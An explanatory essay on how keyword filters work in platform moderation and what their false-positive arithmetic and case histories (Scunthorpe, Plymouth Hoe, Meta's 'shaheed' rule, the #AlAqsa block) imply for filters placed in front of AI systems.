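# What platform moderation teaches about keyword-based AI misuse filters

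## How a keyword filter works

A keyword filter, also called a word list or lexical filter, is a rule that acts on a text when it contains a listed string, regardless of what the text means. Social media sites, chat services and online games have used such filters for moderation for decades. The filters blocked innocent posts, and users who wanted to say a banned thing learned to spell it differently or call it something else. Companies now put the same kind of filter in front of AI systems to stop people from getting help with something harmful. How well it can be expected to work there depends partly on what it compares and what happens after a match.

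### From list to match

Platforms, community administrators and individual users all help write keyword lists. Discord, a chat service made up of separate communities, offers three ready-made lists in English, for insults and slurs, sexual content, and severe profanity. A community's administrators can exempt words from these or write their own lists, with up to 1,000 terms in a rule. Discord keeps the contents of its own lists secret so that people cannot plan around them. On YouTube, creators add words to the platform's default comment filter. Zhong, Nair and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 creators for *The Report Button is Just for Decoration*. One had listed "curry", which she knew was a harmless word, because harassers kept building racial insults out of it.

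A keyword list can also be derived statistically. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) fitted a simple model to comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and took the ten words that counted most heavily towards toxicity. Adding the variants of each word is tedious, whoever writes the list. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a paper on hate speech on Instagram, describes FilterBuddy, a research tool for moderating comments that generates variants automatically and lets users share lists.

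Before matching, a filter may normalise the text, which means turning altered spellings back into a standard form. The simplest step is to ignore capitals. Discord does this for every keyword, according to its *Auto Moderation* documentation. Discourse's forum software lets the administrator choose, according to the reference guide to Watched Words, its word filter. Further steps can turn digits back into the letters they resemble, collapse repeated letters, or delete spaces and punctuation. Normalising is useful because people sometimes misspell words on purpose, and the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives content moderation and spam filtering as two fields where they do. But each step also creates unintended matches. Deleting spaces and punctuation lets the filter find "apple" in "a p p l e" and also in "snap, please".

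The filter then compares the text with its list, and there are four common rules for deciding what matches. Whole-word matching requires the listed word to stand alone. Substring matching accepts it anywhere, even inside a longer word. Discord lets administrators choose between these with asterisks, and also offers two intermediate settings: "cat*" finds words that begin with "cat", and "*cat" finds words that end with it, such as "bobcat". Pattern matching uses a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Nobody can list every email address, for example, but Discord points out that one pattern can cover their format. Approximate matching accepts any word within a set number of single-character changes of the listed one.

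A filter that matches whole words has to detect where each word ends, which is harder in languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. A Discourse user complained that the filter missed the listed word "test" when Chinese characters stood directly on either side. Another user replied that this was intended, because a filter that ignored word boundaries would find a short vulgar word inside "passkey".

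### One list, five sentences

Suppose a forum for pear growers forbids posts about apples, and its filter's list has one entry, "apple". The filter ignores capitals but doesn't otherwise normalise the text. In this example, a pattern rule matches "apple" or "app1e" (with the digit 1) as a whole word, and an approximate rule matches any word that differs from "apple" by one character.

| Sentence | Breaks the forum's rule? | Whole word | Substring | Pattern | Approximate |
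|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My apple tree is in flower. | Yes | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| This app1e is ripe. | Yes | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Our Bramleys won a prize. | Yes | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Pineapples need ample sun. | No | Correctly ignored | False positive | Correctly ignored | False positive |
| My Apple laptop crashed. | No | False positive | False positive | False positive | False positive |

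The fourth sentence matches the substring rule because it contains "pineapples" and the approximate rule because it contains "ample". A Bramley is a cooking apple, but no matching rule will find it, because no string in that sentence resembles the listed word. The laptop sentence contains the exact word but is about a different subject. Case-sensitive matching would let the laptop sentence through, but it would also miss "Apple trees need pruning".

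A false positive is an allowed text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a violating text that it misses (a miss in the table). TP is the number of violating texts that the filter flags, FP the number of false positives, FN the number of false negatives, and TN the number of allowed texts that it does not flag. These counts give three ratios.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really violate the rule, TP / (TP + FP).
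- Recall is the share of violating texts that the filter flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of all allowed texts that the filter acts on, FP / (FP + TN).

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Substring | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/2 |
| Pattern | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Approximate | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/2 |

The base rate is the share of all posts, before any filtering, that violate the rule. Here it is 3/5 in every row because it doesn't depend on the filter. The pattern performs best only because its author happened to anticipate the one altered spelling in the sample.

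The five invented sentences only illustrate the arithmetic. Violations are much rarer on real platforms, which lowers precision. Wei and colleagues ran their ten-word filter over 1.7 million comments from news sites. About 100,000 of these were toxic according to at least half of each comment's labellers, a base rate of 5.9%. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 1.5%, but that still amounts to some 24,000 acceptable comments removed.

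The filter's accuracy, the share of its decisions that were correct, was nearly 95%. That figure is almost useless here because a filter that never acted would have been correct about 94% of the time. Wei and colleagues raise the point because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and they argue that regulators should interpret the word as precision and recall. Platforms have been slow to publish either. Meta first gave global figures on the precision of its enforcement in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

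### What follows a match

A platform has to choose what happens when a post matches a keyword. Discourse offers eight actions. An administrator can block the post, mask the word with black squares, hold the post until staff approve it, or publish it and flag it for review. The other four actions replace the word with another, turn it into a link, tag the topic, or silence a new user whose first post contains it. Discord can block a message before anyone sees it, alert the moderators, or temporarily bar the sender from talking. Some platforms leave a matching post up but keep it out of search results. On Reddit, matches can go into a queue for volunteer moderators. *Think about it like you’re a firefighter* (2025), a study of that queue, describes keyword matches and user reports as its two main sources.

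What a filter does with a match matters as much as its error rate. A moderator can clear a false positive from a review queue in a few seconds, but if the filter blocks matches automatically, an innocent user loses the post. How much the filter reveals to the sender also matters. The game platform Roblox replaces filtered words in chat with hash signs, and *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents users who saw the hash signs and promptly resent the word in another spelling. A visible block therefore helps innocent users see what went wrong, but it also helps people who want to evade the filter.

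### Lists, classifiers and refusals

A learned classifier is a model that scores a text as allowed or not allowed. People label a collection of example texts, and training adjusts the model until its scores agree with their labels, so nobody has to write down the forbidden words. The operator then picks a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Raising this threshold generally means fewer flagged texts, higher precision and lower recall. A word list has no threshold, so its owner can only change the entries or the matching rule.

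Many platforms run both keyword filters and machine-learning classifiers. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch, describes a machine-learning tool with five-point sensitivity scales that works alongside each streamer's own list of blocked terms. Platforms use similar names for different kinds of tools. Twitch calls its learned classifier AutoMod, while Discord uses that name for a set of keyword filters with a learned spam filter alongside them. Reddit's AutoModerator is a rule engine based mostly on words and patterns.

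A chat assistant can also decline a request without a separate filter. The refusal is part of the text the model generates, because training made declining a likely response to requests of that sort. A word-list block, a classifier block and a model refusal can look the same to the user, but they differ in how mistakes are corrected. If a word list blocked the sentence about the laptop, an administrator can find the entry and write an exception in a minute. If a classifier blocked it, developers have to move the threshold or retrain on new examples, and either change affects the results for other texts. If the model refused it, developers have to change the model's instructions or training, and they may never learn which feature of the sentence caused the refusal.

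A hybrid method is also possible, where someone describes the unwanted content in plain language and a general-purpose language model sorts it. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared this method with the two older ones in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*. They asked 37 non-programmers to label 100 political YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove". Each person then had 15 minutes per method to build a filter that reproduced those choices, by writing word rules, labelling more examples for a classifier, or instructing a language model.

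Word rules were about 10 percentage points more precise than the example-trained classifiers, and their precision did not differ significantly from the language model's. Their recall, however, was 23 points lower than the language model's. One participant explained that someone with 1,000 unwanted words must list all 1,000, whereas the language model can generalise from ten. The experiment used a 2024 model and participants who had 15 minutes, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere. But its direction fits the Bramley problem, in which a list misses whatever its author did not think of.

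Developers of an AI system can check text at three points. They can filter the training data, removing documents before the model learns from them. A false positive there blocks no user, but the model loses whatever the document would have taught it. Developers can also check the prompt before the model processes it, or the output before the user sees it. If they check only the output, an innocent question that contains a listed word can still get an answer, as long as the answer contains no listed word. Word lists and classifiers can be used at any of the three points, while a refusal comes from the model itself as it responds to the prompt.

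Commercial products offer such lists, and the examples in their manuals are often mundane. *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, a tutorial on Mozilla.ai's documentation site, builds a list of teenage slang and tests it on the 1908 novel *Anne of Green Gables*, which the filter does not block.

### Why platforms chose lists

The obvious reason to use a keyword filter is speed. PromptGate screens prompts on their way to an AI model, and its *Keyword Blocklist* documentation puts the time to check a typical prompt against 100 listed words at about 10 microseconds, which it describes as negligible compared with a call to the model. At that speed, a platform can check every message before it appears. The filter also always gives the same result for the same text. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) says that a list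 set up to find swear words will find posts that contain them "without fail".

Chad Birch, a volunteer moderator on Reddit, wrote AutoModerator in 2013, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. Each rule combines one or more checks, such as a list of words to look for in a post's title or a minimum account age, with an action for posts that meet all of them. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2021 the tool was removing 103.6 million posts and comments a year, 58.9% of everything that moderators took down. For the second half of 2025, Reddit counted over 81 million removals by moderators, 68.6% of them through automated systems such as AutoModerator. These figures don't separate correct removals from mistaken ones.

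Moderators also like being able to see why the filter acted as it did. Song and colleagues note that rules leave moderators in full control and let them explain a mistake to the person whose post the filter removed. *AppealMod* (2023), a paper on how moderators handle appeals, reports that some moderators have resisted machine-learning replacements partly for this reason.

This transparency has limits. Even when moderators can easily tell what a rule will do to one sentence, its effect on next month's posts is hard to predict. The five Reddit moderators whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no way to estimate a rule's effects in advance, so two of them posted test messages from spare accounts. False positives were hard to find even afterwards, because moderators mostly learned of them when the post's author complained. The lists can also be hard to read. Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed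 to protect minority content creators from online hate* reports that Shagun Jhaver, who helped build FilterBuddy, found that users on many platforms cannot even search the rules they have set up.

In August 2026, Reddit announced Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. The Next Web reported in *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) that Reddit plans for Rules Hub and other new tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. The company had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities. It does not yet consider the system ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), so those communities still use word lists.

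## Why a listed word is weak evidence of misuse

The pear growers' filter flagged two harmless posts, one because "pineapples" contains "apple" and the other because it mentioned Apple, the laptop maker. Real platforms have made both mistakes. They have also penalised people for condemning abuse, and flagged a profile because it contained two words that would be threatening only in a certain order. In such cases, a listed string can be present and still be very weak evidence of what the writer wants.

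### How harmless texts match

The second to fifth letters of Scunthorpe, an English town, spell a vulgar word. When the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up system rejected the town's name, so residents could not register. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) quotes an AOL spokeswoman who told the local newspaper that the company had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense", to Sconthorpe, while technicians worked on removing the block. That April, readers of RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures, mocked the decision. One pointed out that the new spelling contained a French vulgarity, and another that the first two letters of "America" are a vulgar word in Turkish.

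Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. Whole-word matching avoids it, yet platforms kept making the same mistake. In 2016 Facebook let a band post about its Scunthorpe concert but would not let it pay to promote the post. In May 2020 Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of its trending topics during a week when he dominated the news. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* (2020) quotes The Guardian's report that misspellings of his name trended instead, helped by Twitter suggesting them to people typing the correct hashtag. Hashtags are one reason to keep substring matching despite its faults, because they run words together without the spaces that whole-word matching needs.

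Whole-word matching doesn't distinguish between two meanings of the same word. Plymouth Hoe is part of an English city's seafront, and "hoe" is also an insult. In January 2021 Facebook removed posts that named the place, citing its rules on bullying and harassment. One woman had made hats for a community group and wrote "Plymouth Hoe" when people asked where to collect them. Her daughter later asked the group's founder why her mother could no longer comment, according to BBC News' *Facebook apologises for Plymouth Hoe 'error'*. ITV News' *Facebook removes posts featuring 'Plymouth Hoe' for being offensive* (2021) reports that Facebook had marked the word as inappropriate and removed it automatically once someone reported it or a system flagged it.

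Facebook apologised, but in July the word "hoe" caused trouble again in a gardening group in western New York with more than 7,500 members. When someone asked for the group's favourite weeding tool, a member answered "Push pull hoe!" and Facebook replied that the comment broke its standards on harassment and bullying. Elizabeth Licata, one of the group's moderators, tried to explain what a hoe was but never reached a human being. *Hoe no! Facebook snafu spells trouble for gardening group* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by The Independent, reports that Facebook corrected the mistake after the AP asked about it. Facebook then disabled comments on another of the group's posts, about killing beetles, for possible violence or hate speech. Facebook used AI as well as human moderators, so a learned classifier may have been responsible for these mistakes.

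An administrator could add an exception for "Plymouth Hoe", but that would not have helped the gardeners, and somebody has to think of each exception. Innocent users also alter spellings to get past the filter, so an altered spelling is no longer good evidence that somebody has something to hide. A Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a Plymouth page whose administrator asked members to put spaces between the letters, and a user who had started writing "Oe".

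People also repeat offensive words to quote, report or condemn them, which philosophers call mentioning a word rather than using it. Violet, a disabled TikTok creator, told The Markup (2024) that TikTok often removed her replies condemning prejudice against disabled people while leaving up the comments she was replying to. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* recounts how TikTok penalised the British fact-checking organisation for such a video and rejected its appeal. Neither case is known to involve a word list. A likelier example is the email filter that the British Parliament introduced for its members. It interfered with their discussion of the Sexual Offences Bill, which is hard to discuss without writing its name, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *Aggressive Email Filtering Blocks Political Debate*.

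Mention is probably the hardest of these problems for a list to handle. A quotation repeats the original word for word, so any rule that matches one also matches the other. For example, a rule that flags a threatening letter will also flag a message from someone who pastes that letter into a chatbot and asks whether to call the police.

TikTok's mistake with word order came to light in July 2021, when Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator, was editing his profile on Creator Marketplace, a service that connects creators with sponsors. It rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate content, but accepted "supporting white supremacy". TikTok said that it had mistakenly set its hate-speech protections to match phrases "without respect to word order". The filter had also matched letters inside a longer word, as AOL's had. *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s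 pro-Black profile as a threat* (Smith, 2021) explains that it had combined "black" with "audience", which contains "die".

This explanation accounts for how a harmless profile could match, but not for everything Tyler found. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) reports that he also tried "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter", and the service accepted all three. If the rest of the profile stayed the same, ignoring word order should have affected those phrases too, unless whoever chose the list's entries had included one for one group and none for the others. TikTok apologised and said it had fixed the error, and Gizmodo reported that the company also temporarily stopped all creators from editing their profiles.

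More careful string matching could fix AOL's and TikTok's filters, but not Facebook's filter for "hoe", because harmless and offensive comments contain the same word. Only the surrounding text, or the group where the comment appears, distinguishes them.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million prompts a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its word list catches 70% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are probably somewhat better than a real list would achieve. The list's results for one day would look like this:

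| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | about 50,000 | about 50,070 |
| Not flagged | 30 | about 9,949,900 | about 9,949,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 70 / 50,070, or about 0.14%, which means only one flagged prompt in 715 is malicious. If staff checked every flagged prompt at a minute each, the company would need 104 people working eight-hour shifts, and a typical reviewer would see two malicious prompts every three days.

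The general formula uses *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The effect of a match is easier to see in odds, the ratio of malicious to harmless prompts. The odds here start at 1 to 99,999. A match multiplies them by *r*/*f*, which is 0.7 / 0.005 = 140, and so raises them only to about 1 to 714. A factor of 140 would be strong evidence in most settings. For example, if one prompt in 100 were malicious, a match would make malice more likely than not.

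The next table keeps recall at 70% and gives the precision for other base rates and false-positive rates.

| Malicious prompts per 10 million | *f* = 5% | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 0.05% | *f* = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 12% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 59% | 93% | 99% |

A tenfold increase in the base rate improves precision by almost exactly as much as a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate, but only the cut reduces the number of harmless prompts flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the list flags about 50,000 harmless prompts a day whether 100 prompts are malicious or 100,000. The false-positive rate is also the only one of the two that the company can change by improving its filter.

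Raising recall would hardly improve precision here. Even a list that caught all 100 malicious prompts would have a precision of only 0.2%. For half of all flagged prompts to be malicious at 70% recall, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.0007%, or seven in every million harmless prompts.

Wei and colleagues tested a ten-word filter on news comments. More than half of what it removed was toxic, but only because toxic comments were fairly common there. If its recall and false-positive rate somehow stayed the same on the AI company's prompts, it would flag 33 malicious prompts and about 150,000 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 0.02%. A word list's good record on a platform with plenty of abuse is therefore a poor guide to its precision for an AI company when misuse is rare.

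If the company waited for a second match from the same account, it would still be likely to penalise people who have an ordinary reason to keep using a word. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and the list's error rates apply to accounts as they do to prompts. If matches were independent of each other, a second one would multiply the odds of malice by 140 again and raise the probability to about 16%. But matches are not independent, because people who garden mention hoes repeatedly, and a nurse or a locksmith uses the vocabulary of the job every working day. Licata worried about repeated matches because Facebook can shut down a whole group after too many violations.

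### What platforms disclose about their mistakes

Platforms rarely publish the false-positive rate of a word list. They are more likely to disclose how many of their decisions were wrong overall or were reversed on appeal, and these figures cover every moderation method.

Meta said in January 2025 that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That implies a precision of 80% to 90%, with hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals a day, or under 0.2% of all content. In the example, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would flag about 20,000 harmless prompts and have a precision of 0.35%. Meta's precision is much higher partly because it has so much violating content to remove. Its estimate covers removals in general, including those by learned classifiers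 and human reviewers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first through the platform. Users have appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

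The 30% and 52% figures cover only appealed decisions, so they can't be read as error rates for moderation as a whole. People mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so appealed decisions should contain more mistakes than decisions in general. But many people with a good case never appeal, and the reversal figures miss those mistakes. The appeals process can also discourage people. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge decisions. The 50 million reversals show that platforms make mistakes on a large scale, but we can't tell how many of them involved word lists.

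Some dispute figures also mix opposite kinds of error. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, hears complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as posts and accounts they took down. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Davies (2026), writing for Euronews, reports a figure of 70% for 1,400 cases, but this figure concerns hate speech that platforms had failed to remove. Such false negatives don't measure how often a filter blocks innocent people.

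Better figures may come, because since March 2026 the largest platforms have used a common template for the reports that the Digital Services Act requires. According to the European Commission, readers can now compare the volume of decisions across platforms by category. But the quality of the data is still in question. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that officials and platforms met on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the rules.

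### When false positives are worth the cost

A defender of word lists could accept all of this and reply that false positives do little harm. A harmless user who is blocked loses a minute rewording a question, while one malicious prompt might contribute to a disaster. On this view, stopping 70 people who mean harm justifies 50,000 small annoyances a day.

The reply may be right, but it depends on numbers that the severity of the harm does not supply. Let *H* be the average harm that follows if the system answers a malicious prompt, counting the many cases in which nothing happens. Let *s* be the share of that harm that a block really prevents, given that some people will reword the request or find the information elsewhere. Let *c* be the average cost of blocking a harmless prompt. Compared with having no filter, the list is worth using if

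70 × *s* × *H* > 50,000 × *c*

or, rearranged, if *sH* is more than about 714 times *c*.

Suppose a wrongful block costs a user the equivalent of $1, a successful attack would do $100 million of damage, and a block prevents 10% of the expected harm. If one malicious prompt in 10,000 would lead to an attack, the expected harm per malicious prompt, *H*, is $10,000. The filter then prevents $70,000 of expected harm a day at a cost of $50,000, and the defender is right. If only one in a million would lead to an attack, *H* is $100, and the filter prevents $700 of expected harm a day for the same $50,000. A successful attack does the same damage in both cases. Whether the filter is worth its cost depends on how often an answer leads to an attack and how often a block stops it, and the company can't learn either from its count of matches.

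The harm from a false positive also varies much more than the reply assumes. Google's SafeSearch once filtered out the Sussex Archaeological Society because of the last three letters of "Sussex". According to Smith's history of the Scunthorpe problem, Google engineer Matt Cutts defended the filter in 2004 by saying that most people who had chosen to turn it on accepted some excess caution. That is a good argument, at least for searchers, when people choose the filter themselves. But the archaeologists had not chosen it, and people whose AI system comes with a compulsory word list have no choice either.

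The harm from false positives can also build up over time, and it falls more heavily on people whose work or ordinary speech contains listed words. Even if false positives were spread evenly, a person who sent ten prompts a day would have about 18 harmless ones blocked in a year. *How spam filters dictated Canadian magazine's fate* (Sheerin, 2010) reports that the Canadian history magazine *The Beaver* changed its name after 90 years because spam filters, particularly in schools, kept blocking its attempts to reach readers. Nick Wright, who ran a network of history and photography groups on Facebook, closed several of them in frustration at the platform's AI-led moderation. One had 141,500 members, according to KQED. Valuing each blocked post at $1 would miss most of what these people lost.

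The simple comparison leaves out that some false positives make people less safe. People reporting abuse and legislators writing laws against it, for example, have good reason to repeat dangerous or abusive words. If a filter blocks them, *c* includes the harm they would have prevented. A company that counts only wasted minutes will therefore underestimate *c*, especially in the subjects where it worries most about misuse.

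Even a filter that passes the test may not be a good choice. If *sH* were more than 100,000 times *c*, blocking all 10 million prompts would also pass, because the benefit of stopping the 100 malicious ones would outweigh the burden on everyone else. The company should instead ask what the list adds to its other safeguards. Suppose a learned classifier already stops 60 of the 70 malicious prompts that the list flags, but none of the 50,000 harmless ones. The list then stops only 10 more malicious prompts, so *sH* must exceed 5,000 times *c* to justify it. The company can lower *c* by using a match to trigger a closer check instead of an automatic block, so that a smaller benefit would justify the list.

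## Whose ordinary language gets blocked

The last example assumed that the AI company's word list flagged 0.5% of every user's harmless prompts, so a person who sent ten a day lost about 18 a year. Suppose instead that a listed word is part of everyday speech for 2% of users, so the filter flags 10% of their harmless prompts and only 0.3% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is still about 0.5%, but at ten prompts a day, each person in the small group loses 365 prompts a year, while everyone else loses about 11. The small group gets about 40% of all false positives, and the company can't see this in its overall rate.

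In practice, false positives also fall repeatedly on the same communities, because whoever adds a word to a list usually has one of its meanings in mind, and these communities use it differently. The same word may be a religious honorific, a greeting between friends, or a biologist's ordinary vocabulary. People who have been insulted with a word for years sometimes adopt it as a name for themselves, and they also need it to tell someone what happened.

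### "Shaheed"

English speakers usually translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but it can also mean "witness" or be a first name or surname. Speakers of Arabic and of the many languages that have borrowed the word use it for soldiers who die for their country and for people who die in accidents or disasters. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch shooting.

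Meta keeps a secret list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, based partly on the US government's lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Until 2024 it removed posts that called anyone on that list "shaheed". The rule was narrower than a simple keyword filter because users could call anyone else "shaheed", but when a post used the word for someone on the list, the rest of the post hardly mattered. Meta normally lets users report on, neutrally discuss or condemn dangerous people, but it made no such exception for "shaheed". A news outlet could quote someone else calling a listed person "shaheed" but could not do so in its own voice.

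In February 2023 Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation independently, whether to keep the rule. In the request, Meta estimated that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It said in a footnote that it had based this estimate on what policy experts and reviewers had told it, and that nobody had run a statistical analysis. Meta had firmer evidence that the word was the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, in content it reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022.

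The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, describes the kinds of posts the rule caught. In one, a resident complains about the condition of a local road whose name includes the honorific and the name of someone on Meta's list. In another, a government announces that a listed person has died. In a third, a human rights defender condemns the state for executing a listed person. Meta had found in its own research that reporters in Pakistan call listed people "shaheed" without sharing their ideology.

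In another of the Board's examples, someone mourns a relative killed in a terrorist attack, calls the relative "shaheed" and condemns the attackers, who are on the list. The rule allowed this post, but the Board thought such posts risked being removed by mistake because they contained both the word and a listed name. An audit that compares moderators' decisions with the rule would catch that mistake. It would not catch the removal of the complaint about the road, because the moderator applied the rule correctly there. A platform can therefore report high precision for a rule that removes a great deal of harmless speech.

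Users also received a "severe strike" for each removal and could lose their accounts after several. Facebook pages reach the threshold for penalties sooner than personal profiles do, so Meta expected news outlets and popular pages to be affected more than ordinary users.

### The case for keeping the ban

Terrorist organisations do use "shaheed" to glorify people who kill for them. In its request, Meta cites a man convicted in Denmark of plotting an attack, who had written in a chat that he wanted to "die as a Shaheed". A flat ban also means moderators don't have to guess at intentions, which a single post often doesn't reveal. Meta had consulted 44 outside experts and organisations from 2020 onwards without settling on a better policy. But it had no concrete data connecting this use of the word with violence.

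Meta offered the Board two alternatives to the ban. Under one, moderators would first establish that a post was reporting, condemnation or something else permitted, then check that it contained no praise or sign of violence. Under the other, they would make only the second check. Meta expected the second alternative to be easier to enforce and to remove the least content, but warned that it could let through posts meant to legitimise terrorist attacks.

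The Board recommended something close to this more permissive alternative. It kept two of Meta's six proposed signs of violence and narrowed a third. Moderators would look for a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that was on Meta's list. A post with one of these signs could still stay up if it was neutral discussion, reporting or condemnation.

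A minority of Board members disagreed. Some thought the word's role in radicalisation was dangerous enough to justify the ban. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on how much harm the ban prevented or how many harmless posts it removed, and preferred to err on the side of safety. If the ban had been the only protection against terrorist propaganda, the minority might have had the better argument. But Meta would still have its rules against glorifying terrorists, inciting violence and representing banned groups. The majority could therefore judge the ban by what it added to those rules, and thought the benefit was too small to justify the harm.

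The Board reports that after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, researchers examined more than 12,000 public posts containing "shaheed" and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza, which shows that a great many people were using the word to mourn. The figure is weaker evidence that few people used it to praise Hamas, because the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta may already have removed posts that praised the group.

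Before changing the rule, Meta tested the new guidance on real posts from countries where the word is common. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the Board's three signs caught "the most potentially harmful content" without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta then agreed to adopt them in full. It gave no count of the harmful posts the new rule would miss, and said it did not expect to publish its accuracy by language or region, so outsiders can't check whether Meta still removes too much or now removes too little. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, objects in *Shaheed* that the looser policy allows prohibited content to stay up.

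### How a mosque got onto a blocklist

On 7 May 2021, during protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem, Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque while people were praying. Hamas soon fired rockets at Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza. Al-Aqsa is one of the holiest sites in Islam, and people were using #AlAqsa extensively in posts about it. On 11 May Meta learned that its platforms were hiding the hashtag from search results.

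Meta later hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to review its conduct during the crisis. BSR found that an employee in Meta's outsourced services had been taking terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa to the list of blocked hashtags, leaving out "Brigade", the only word that distinguished the group from the mosque.

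More careful string matching could not have prevented this, since the hashtag exactly matched an entry on the blocklist. Somebody who knew the region would probably have caught the mistake in seconds, but no such person had to approve the entry. People searching for news of the mosque under its own name could not find the posts, but the block didn't delete them, so a count of wrongful removals would miss the episode.

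Meta (2022) responded by requiring its internal experts to approve any keyword an outside contractor suggests. Meta (2023) later said it knew of no comparable error since. That is mildly reassuring, though the company began investigating the first error only after it was reported. In 2024 Meta also audited its slur lists in 22 countries that were holding elections, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

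BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, but it found that several apparently neutral practices affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. Meta relied on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. A company that builds its list from these designations will get more matches in Arabic, both correct and mistaken. Meta also had a learned classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

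Relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew. In Hebrew it left up more content that broke its rules, including incitement. So Palestinians lost legitimate posts, and both Israelis and Palestinians had less protection from threats in Hebrew. BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language, so it could not say how much enforcement each language should have received.

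### Reclaimed words

Insults pose a harder problem than "shaheed", because the people an insult targets may want moderators to block it and also want to use it themselves. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use against effeminate men. The user wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of the words, did not condone their use, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta's rules allowed this, but one of the words was on its list of slurs, and what happened next shows that a written exception can give users little protection.

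Two users reported the post within three hours, both for sexual content. One moderator left it up, and another removed it as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Someone then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal. All five moderators were fluent in Arabic. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), Meta finally restored the post only because one of its employees happened to flag it for a higher level of review.

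Three of the five people who checked here got it wrong, even though a closer check should catch false positives. Meta couldn't explain why, because it doesn't require moderators to record their reasons. The Board suspected that the guidance was inadequate and recommended translating it from English into the moderators' own dialects of Arabic. The check only helps if the people doing it know when the exception applies and feel free to use it.

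The author also told the Board that homophobic trolls often reported the account's posts in large numbers. Trolls can use a slur list to silence the gay men it is meant to protect by reporting a post until a moderator sees the listed word and removes it.

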